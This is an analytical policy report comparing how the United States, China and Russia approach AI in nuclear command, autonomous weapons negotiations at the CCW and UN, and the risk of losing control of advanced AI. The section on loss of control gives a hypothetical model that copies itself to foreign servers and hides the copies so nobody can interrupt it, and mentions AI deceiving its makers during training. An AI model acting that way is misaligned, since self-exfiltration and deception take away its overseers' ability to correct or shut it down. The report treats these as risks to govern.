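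In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted for the first time on AI in nuclear command systems. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Mexico drafted the resolution, which is not binding and passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

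| State | Clearest statement on human control | Vote on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 paper with Britain and France; 2024 statement with China | Against |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States | Abstained |
| Russia | No comparable statement by February 2025 | Against |
| Britain and France | 2022 paper with the United States | Against |

The American, British and French votes seem at odds with their own promise. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the three objected because the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. The resolution does mention benefits, but mainly for disarmament and its verification. China gave similar reasons for abstaining, and some states without nuclear weapons partly agreed. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained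 because risks and opportunities needed a better balance, and Switzerland, which voted in favour, thought one paragraph might overstate the risk of AI errors. Egypt regretted that the nuclear states had rejected Mexico's attempts at compromise.

According to a United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate instead objected that the resolution was premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The point about definitions has some merit, since Su and colleagues found that even "nuclear command, control and communications" means different things in different countries. In China it refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American term also includes the infrastructure for planning and decision-making.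 But Russia could make a promise about its own weapons without a shared definition, as the United States, Britain and France did in 2022.

Whether a state has nuclear weapons explains its vote better than its strategic culture does. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, although they include democracies and autocracies with very different military traditions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. China and India promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which might make a limit on AI easier for them to accept, but Pakistan makes no such promise and also abstained.

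Current politics may have hardened the American position. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but against it in 2025. The American delegation said it feared centralised global control of the technology. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, with Russia and the United States again voting against. Britain and France did not join them, which suggests that on the nuclear resolution they were protecting their freedom to run their own arsenals, and that American objections by then went further.

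## How have the three behaved in talks on autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. The five so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States adopted the most recent in 2003.

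### Why one state can stop everything

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal by objecting. The practice covers procedure as well as substance, which means a state can stop a meeting by refusing to accept its agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office thinks consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

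States other than the great powers have also used this veto. In 2011 the United States and other large producers wanted a protocol restricting some cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. About 50 states blocked it, mostly because they had already banned such weapons in a separate treaty and feared that a weaker rule would make the weapons acceptable again. The consensus rule favors states that want to keep things as they are, which in these talks means those that want no new rules, because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

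In 1995 the CCW's parties outlawed lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Russia, China and the United States hardly needed these weapons, and all three later joined the protocol. Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were in their war plans, and they have stayed out of the 1997 and 2008 treaties against them, which other states negotiated outside the CCW. The three countries thus made the same choices well before the argument about AI, despite their different military traditions.

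A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, has done the work on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2017. Its instructions have changed slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for something more definite, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary code, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could keep working on the same draft.

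### Three positions on paper

Russia accepts that people must control weapons but insists that each state decide for itself what form the control takes. In its June 2026 paper, it also argues that existing law already restricts military AI and that talks on prohibitions would be premature until states agree on basic terms. Russia wants to keep ethics and human rights law out of the discussion and relies instead on Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The article does not prescribe how to carry out the check or oblige a state to reveal the result. Russia considers both omissions strengths because they leave room for national differences.

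Russia also opposes any discussion of "reliability, explainability and traceability", which it considers subjective rather than legal terms. Yet its own list of ways to keep a weapon under human control starts with greater reliability. These positions are consistent if Russia regards reliability as a matter for its own engineers and does not want a standard that foreigners could apply to their work.

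China sounds closest to supporting a ban. In April 2018 its delegates said they wanted a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not against their development. But China's position paper that month listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
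- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and may develop abilities that people did not expect.

China would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on weapons that cannot be stopped and that kill indiscriminately, because few commanders would want them. In 2022 it distinguished more explicitly between "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said a treaty should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time and they can comply with the law of war.

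The United States argues that the law of war already applies, that better guidance can spare civilians, and that states should share good practice. In December 2021 American diplomats proposed a voluntary code of conduct. In 2023 they and several allies submitted draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as weapons designed to attack civilians. Existing law already forbids such weapons. The draft followed much the same reasoning as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which bans no type of weapon.

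The three definitions classify the same weapon differently. In the earlier example, a drone is released over a desert to attack any tank it finds. If an operator watches and can call it back, the drone is autonomous under the American definition but not under China's 2018 definition, because the operator can stop it and it attacks only tanks. Russia's 2024 definition probably excludes it too, since an operator has some part in the mission, and a drone that destroys itself in the attack might also be excluded as ordnance. All three governments could sign a text in favour of human control and still keep this drone.

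The expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has come closer to the American definition of an autonomous weapon than to the Russian or Chinese one. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Russia and China let this pass but gave up little by doing so, because the group had agreed that nothing was final until everything was. Agreement in principle has been fragile before. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures to prevent the development*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reports that at an earlier session Russia and the United States objected even to references to human control as a critical issue.

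### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how states vote when none has a veto, though its resolutions are not binding. Austria and other supporters of a treaty have brought a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member. The 2023 figures below come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The 2024 and 2025 figures come from two reports by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The latest vote comes from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

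| First Committee vote | What the resolution asked for | For, against, abstaining | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164, 5, 8 | Against | Abstained | For |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161, 3, 13 | Against | Did not oppose | For |
| 2025 | Completion of the expert group's elements, with a view to negotiations | 156, 5, 8 | Against | Did not oppose | Against |
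| 2026 | An advance to negotiations in the CCW | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Did not oppose | Against |

The full Assembly votes again a few weeks later. It recorded 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. On 1 December 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Support has been broad and fairly steady, although the resolutions went from requesting a report to requesting negotiations.

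Russia has opposed every version of the resolution. The United States changed sides in 2025, which may have been because the resolution had become more demanding, now mentioning future negotiations, or because Donald Trump had returned to office. The change of government is the better explanation, because that autumn it also reversed its vote on the separate resolution about military AI in general. But the wording may also have contributed, since the Biden administration opposed a binding treaty in Geneva and never had to vote on a text that asked for negotiations as plainly as the 2026 one did.

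### Who signed at the summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, as a forum for voluntary commitments. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the closing document, and both the United States and China declined.

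| Summit | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Russia could not sign in The Hague because the Dutch did not invite it after its invasion of Ukraine. It now calls the summits "destructive". It says a small group of countries writes standards there and then presents them to everyone else as finished. Russia also says the idea of "responsible" use would leave those countries free to act while restricting the technology of states they dislike, and it asks who decides what is responsible.

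Any voluntary standard raises the question of who judges whether a state meets it, and Russia prefers that each state judge itself. Its paper rejects international oversight of military AI without states' consent and would make all exchange of information voluntary.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh was due to decide what would follow the expert group's mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for negotiations. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair later told diplomats that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the report as "significantly watered down" but as still allowing for a stronger decision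 in November.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

On 12 and 13 November, before the conference began, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to proceed only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". It also wanted a guarantee that the slot would end if any party complained of a breach. Its main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the condition a "prospective veto"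 over what observers say. The United States also objected to it, so Washington and Moscow were not simply acting together.

Russia had used this tactic before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how the same dispute forced the parties' annual meeting into informal session in November 2024. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda again at the opening of the review conference on Monday 16 November 2026. Diplomats discussed the substance later in the week, much of it in private.

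A clear majority of states backed negotiations on a protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. The legal news service Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But almost every draft of the text was weaker than the one before. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account, and the table follows its sequence.

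| Time | State of the text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | Starting point |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | Brackets around every operative part; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" | Both the verb and the product are in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies and codifies existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | New prohibitions become a secondary aim |
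| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument of binding and non-binding parts that would presumably become a protocol, then the same without the presumption | A treaty is no longer the expected result |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing settles whether the instrument binds anyone |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The verb goes, and so do the prohibitions |

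Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and had a reason to present the outcome as a defeat. But news agencies confirm the main points. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) carries a Reuters report on a draft from that Friday, which asked states to "progressively develop further rules", as did the afternoon version Løvold describes. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms the final verb and the 2028 date. Jurist adds that under the draft final document, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol. Løvold is the only source for the order of the changes during the night.

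The new mandate says "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", the word that supporters of a treaty fought hard for, but this does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty five years later. The loss of the word "protocol" matters more, since the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The new mandate is still a small advance on the earlier ones, because the group may now write an instrument, where it previously could write only measures or elements. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

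### Who blocked what

Russia did most of the visible blocking. It held up the agenda, repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments on Friday, and reportedly refused to accept either "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions" in the final hours. Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. That may have been true, or it may have been a bargaining tactic, since other delegations would have more reason to concede if they believed the Russian delegation couldn't.

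The American role is harder to judge. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, and Reuters reported that American and Russian delegates gathered around Thöni as the deadline approached. Løvold describes both delegations cutting down the draft, but reports only Russian objections for the last two changes. The Americans may have been willing to accept the 2 a.m. text, which no longer contained a promise of a treaty, or they may have disliked it and let Russia take the blame. Under a consensus rule, one objection is enough to block a text, so other opponents can stay silent and the record may understate how many governments object.

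Neither Løvold's account of the last night nor the Reuters, Associated Press and Jurist reports mention a Chinese position. China did not stop the final text, and no source reports that it fought for a stronger one. Silence suits the Chinese government, whose officials treat ambiguity as useful, because China can still say it supports a ban while others prevent one. But most of the bargaining took place in closed meetings, where China may have said more than the reporters learned.

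### Interest, politics or tradition?

Russia and the United States have very different ideas about war, yet both refused to negotiate a treaty. The simplest explanation is that both are developing autonomous weapons and want to keep the option of using them. This explanation also fits their earlier choices about mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, as well as the positions of Pakistan and India. Pakistan has wanted a ban since 2013 and pressed the conference to act, while its rival India, which has a larger defence industry, voted against the 2023 resolution.

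A narrower version of this explanation, based on relative power, fits their behaviour less well. It correctly predicts that the United States, as the leading state, will reject binding limits. But it also predicts that Russia, which lags behind, will want limits on American AI, and Russia has resisted new rules. It was already doing so in 2017, years before the war in Ukraine made cheap drones so important to it, so a wish to protect those drones doesn't explain its original position. Its own paper suggests another reason, which is that it expects its rivals to write the rules in their favour. But a theory that predicts both support and opposition from a weaker state explains very little.

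China's record seems to better fit the prediction that a challenger loses interest in limits as it catches up. It signed the text put forward in The Hague but not those in Seoul or A Coruña. However, three summits are limited evidence, and each text was different. China has also not withdrawn its support for a treaty against the weapons it calls unacceptable.

Regime type explains little about these votes. Russia opposed all four resolutions and China opposed none, although both are authoritarian. The five states that opposed the 2026 resolution were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and two with elected governments, the United States and Israel.

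Current politics explains why the United States went from voting in favour twice to voting against twice, and from signing at the summits to refusing. It does not explain why the Biden administration also rejected binding rules. Trump was not refusing every agreement on AI either, since he reached an understanding with Xi Jinping in the same month as the conference.

Strategic culture explains more about what each government offers instead of a treaty. The United States tends to express restraint through law and procedure, so one would expect it to support approval processes and good practice and to resist a ban. American diplomats have argued for that position since at least 2021. Russia rejects even voluntary standards if a group of other countries wrote them. This is hard to explain by military interest alone, because a voluntary standard would not have required Russia to give up any drones.

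Anna Nadibaidze examines Russian statements to the CCW from 2014 to 2022 in *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022). She finds that two parts of Russia's idea of itself as a great power guide its position. One is promoting a multipolar world, in which no single state or bloc sets the rules. The other is demanding that others recognise Russia as an equal participant in world affairs. Both give Russia reason to prefer a forum where it has a veto to a summit that excludes it.

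Events since her study fit this argument. In October 2025 the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov declared an "unwavering commitment" to the CCW (Vorontsov, 2025, *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*), and Russia wanted the expert group to continue after 2026. Russia also put great effort into a dispute, unrelated to weapons, over when the European Union may speak.

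But a government that only wanted to prevent a treaty would also praise the forum where it could block one, and would use procedure to waste time. The EU's speeches condemned Russia's war, which is enough to explain why Russia wanted them scheduled at the end of the day. Russia's criticism of the summits is better evidence for Nadibaidze, since it could have ignored documents that do not bind it, though Moscow may fear that voluntary standards will later become law. Her argument also concerns status more than force. If she is right, the beliefs that shape Russian diplomacy are different from the beliefs about mass, central command and surprise attack that make up Russia's military tradition.

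Bode and colleagues look for an explanation in the weapons already in use. If decades of using automated air defences and loitering munitions have set the level of control that officers consider normal, diplomats will defend that level in Geneva. This could explain why countries with different traditions take similar positions, since their air defence crews do similar work. It could also explain why Russia's definition excludes ordnance and why China would ban only weapons that are impossible to stop, as both positions leave existing types of weapon out of a ban.

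It is hard to separate the influence of practice from that of interest, because a state that has bought a weapon is both used to it and has a reason to protect it. Timing helps somewhat. In 2017 Russia told the expert group that the main problem in discussing autonomous weapons was a lack of working examples, yet it already opposed new rules. If Russia meant what it said, its opposition came before the practice that should have caused it. If it was leaving out its automated air defences, Bode and colleagues could count the statement as support, because officers had grown so used to those systems that nobody thought of them as autonomous.

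Their view of what should happen next depends less on this dispute. They doubted that a forum that decides by consensus could overcome the differences among the three, and argued that a treaty would need a group of states willing to lead a process elsewhere. Several campaigners drew the same conclusion after the November conference, and the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross had called for a parallel process the week before it opened. The mine and cluster munitions treaties began this way, but Russia, China and the United States have not joined either one.

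## How do the three governments treat the risk of losing control of advanced AI?

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an advanced AI system. This danger differs from that of an autonomous weapon, which attacks because someone built it to attack and switched it on. Suppose a company uses a model to cut the cost of running its data centres. The model calculates that it will do the job better if nobody can interrupt it, so it copies itself to servers abroad and hides the copies. No government has attacked anyone, and the country that built the model may be in as much danger as its rivals.

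Agreement on this risk ought to be easier than agreement on weapons was in Geneva. A weapons treaty requires each state to give up something that might help it win a war, whereas no state gains from an AI that nobody controls. But reducing the risk may require states to slow development or share secrets, and a rival that accepts more risk could pull ahead.

### China: a warning in the Party's journal

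On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later in a digest, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

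*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It also cautions that some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI that keeps improving itself, and that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

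The warning also takes up one sentence of a long essay. 青原 gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, and blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. 青原 recommends red lines, early warning, emergency response and keeping AI under human control at all times, but also wants room for industry to experiment and does not call for a slowdown. Because the great powers distrust each other, 青原 proposes that they begin with less sensitive work such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it delays work on the one danger that 青原 thinks could end the human species. The essay closes by comparing AI to a fine horse that people must ride well, which assumes that people will want to use it.

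In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed, among future risks, AI that copies itself, seeks outside power and tries to take control from people. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that when warnings from American researchers drew attention in China two years later, policymakers there were already preparing for some of the same risks. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). Such standards would apply during a model's design and training as well as after its release, which matters for loss of control because a system could learn to deceive its makers before any customer uses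 it. The promise will mean little, however, until the agency publishes tests that a model can fail.

Xi Jinping said at the White House on 24 September that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)), but he did not propose any limits.

Chinese companies are working towards the kind of system that *Qiushi* warns about. jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The Chinese government could stop such work more easily than an American president could, and whether it does will be better evidence of how worried officials are than the essay is.

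### The United States: alarmed companies, a confident president

In the United States, the loudest warnings came from people who build AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over what he considered reckless risks. A senior safety researcher at the company put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade at 10 per cent, a personal judgement that nobody knows how to check. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was also easing its pace. Amodei added that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead as a result.

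President Trump saw less reason to slow down. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland that month. On the day he received Xi, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he would stand by his opposition to guardrails. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he had revoked a Biden order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

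The administration does not deny that advanced AI could go wrong, but it resists binding limits, especially any that foreigners help to write. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they reach their answers, and for government testing of frontier models for national security risks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed talks with China but said they must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

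Some members of Congress, by contrast, want strict limits. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). The magazine objects that the bill's definitions would cover systems already on sale. The bill has not become law, and it would need either the signature of a president who opposes much milder curbs or enough votes to override his veto. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

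### Russia: losing control to whom?

Russia's national AI strategy dates from 2019, and Putin approved a thorough revision in February 2024. The revised text defines AI as technology that imitates human thinking, can find solutions without a preset algorithm, and produces results that match or exceed those of people. Official policy thus accepts that a machine could surpass its makers, a possibility Buravlev and Vetoshkin ruled out.

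The safety principle in Russia's AI strategy forbids using AI to harm people deliberately and says developers should prevent or minimise other bad effects. But the strategy also makes sovereignty a principle, and gives it much more practical content. Russia must be sufficiently independent in AI and should prefer domestic technology. The strategy lists scarce computing power and "unfriendly" states' restrictions on access to technology among the obstacles. Its main numerical targets cover areas such as computing capacity, graduates, economic growth and public trust, but none measures whether people can still correct or stop an advanced system.

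One Russian document does address loss of control directly. In October 2021 leading Russian technology companies signed a voluntary code of AI ethics. Its clause on recursive self-improvement calls on developers to cooperate in identifying ways of creating "strong" AI, meaning systems with general abilities, and in preventing the threats such systems might bring. It also says the state should control the use of strong AI. The drafters saw the danger early but seem to have assumed that a state could control such a system once it existed.

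Putin has spoken about the dangers of both losing control of AI and depending on foreign systems. In 2017 he told schoolchildren that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it would become "the ruler of the world". In November 2023 he said it was unacceptable and dangerous for foreign systems to dominate in Russia, and complained that Western models ignored Russian culture. He spoke most clearly about control in a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He said that AI research could not be stopped, any more than gunpowder could, but that states would reach an agreement once humanity recognised that uncontrolled development of AI was a threat, as they had on nuclear weapons. In November 2025 he returned to the subject of dependence and called for a national task force to develop Russian generative AI.

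These texts treat dependence on foreign technology as the immediate danger and loss of control as a later one, which is reasonable for a country without a leading model. The strategy aims to raise Russia's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop in 2030. The American supercomputer Frontier alone passed 1 exaflop in 2022, though the figures may not be directly comparable. A government so far behind has less cause to fear that its own engineers will build something they cannot stop. But it could still suffer from someone else's mistake, so Putin's willingness to wait for a general agreement suggests either that he is not worried about this risk or that he thinks Russia can do little about it.

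### One agreement in two versions

Reuters reported on 21 July that Washington and Beijing were planning official talks on AI (cited in Asia Times, 2026). Days before Xi's visit, officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) treats these exchanges as part of the two countries' trade consultations. That explains why the communiqués after the summit refer to the "next" exchange, although the dialogue was new.

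The White House published the American text late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines of both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
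| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | An agreement to set up a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | An agreement to set up a bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

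The sentences match so closely that negotiators probably agreed on one text and each government then substituted its own terms. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese sentences do not support this claim, and the English-language announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), also uses only "AI".

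The difference between the two terms is cosmetic only if they are synonyms, and most researchers, along with the sponsors of the bill in Congress, use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. If a hacker used an ordinary commercial model to shut down a city's water supply, China's text would plainly cover it as an AI incident. An American official could follow the president's usage and discuss the attack, or avoid discussing it by saying that no superintelligence was involved. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" may also mislead the public, since the talks need not cover superintelligence.

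The other differences in wording are smaller. "By November" would allow Washington to count an earlier meeting, unlike "in November". "Established" implies that the dialogue already exists, while the Chinese wording records an agreement to create it.

Both texts require little. The governments will exchange views, but neither promises to test a model, slow its training or let anyone inspect it, and neither text defines an incident. Stan reports that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The quoted lines include no such threshold and set no deadline for a warning. A government can also only report incidents it knows about, and if a private company's model escapes, the company's engineers will know first.

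The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A runaway military AI could therefore fall under the AI channel, the military one or both. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)).

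By November the dialogue had produced few visible results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side, told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue existed and that the two countries were setting up a channel for prompt warning of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state agency's report of the speech, does not say that any session had taken place. No other available account describes one that month, unless the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange. The officials may have met without announcing it.

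### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said the two "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, a word he had avoided in September. Bessent gave the only detailed account, in a television interview that Reuters reported and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries. He described the understanding in three ways:

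- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed this. jacquesthibs describes China's own record of the meeting as short and says it adds little detail, and no available Chinese statement repeats Bessent's wording. That wording does not contradict Chinese policy, since the *PLA Daily* regularly makes the same point about commanders. Beijing may have agreed and seen no need to announce it, or Xi may have said something general that Bessent made more precise. The understanding rests on an American account of the conversation until both governments publish the same wording.

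The three versions also differ in scope, since the first covers "any" military decision and the other two cover only "major" actions. The table applies them to some cases from earlier chapters and a few obvious new ones.

| Use of AI | "Any military decisions" | "Major" actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear weapon | Covered | Covered |
| Ordering the first air strikes of a war | Covered | Covered |
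| Choosing the 900th target of a campaign already under way | Covered | Probably not |
| A drone searching a desert for tanks | Covered | Probably not |
| A ship's gun shooting down missiles by itself | Covered | No |
| A cyber attack on a power grid | Covered | Depends on who decides what is major |

The broad version would go well beyond Directive 3000.09, which lets some defensive weapons fire without anyone approving the shot. It seems unlikely that Trump gave that up in conversation, so the narrow version is probably the real one, and it leaves out most of what armies want autonomy for. The word "launched" narrows it further, because a person could start an operation and leave the machines to run it. "Involved" is also weak, because it does not require a person to approve an attack or even to have time to think about it. The Chinese officers' scheme for dispatching strikes like deliveries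 would be allowed, since a commander approves the target list at the start.

The size of a military action is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If an autonomous patrol boat sank a coastguard vessel near Taiwan, nobody would consider it a major operation until the other side responded. A rule that exempts small actions would therefore do the least to prevent the accidents most likely to start an unintended war. It would still be useful if both governments accepted it, because it would extend the 2024 Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons to large conventional attacks.

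American conduct that week suggests that the guardrails were limited. On Monday the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. On Friday, as Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were helping to weaken the text on autonomous weapons. Bessent said in the interview that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead.

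### Fear, politics or tradition?

Some analysts told ABC News that out-of-control AI is in theory a shared threat, because human extinction would not spare either country. Such fears were circulating in September, but the talks were already being prepared in July, before September's resignation and slowdown. Those events therefore cannot have prompted the talks, though they may have moved the subject up the agenda.

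Statements from the American and Chinese governments suggest that each fears the other more than it fears losing control of AI. Bessent warned of Chinese models used in cyber attacks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, and pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. A channel for discussing incidents makes sense between rivals who think this way. If an AI escaped from a Chinese company and attacked an American power station, Beijing would badly want Washington to believe that it was not an act of war. Bessent said in November that one aim of the dialogue was to prevent misunderstandings. On this reading, the two governments have agreed to limit the consequences of losing control but have not yet done anything to prevent it.

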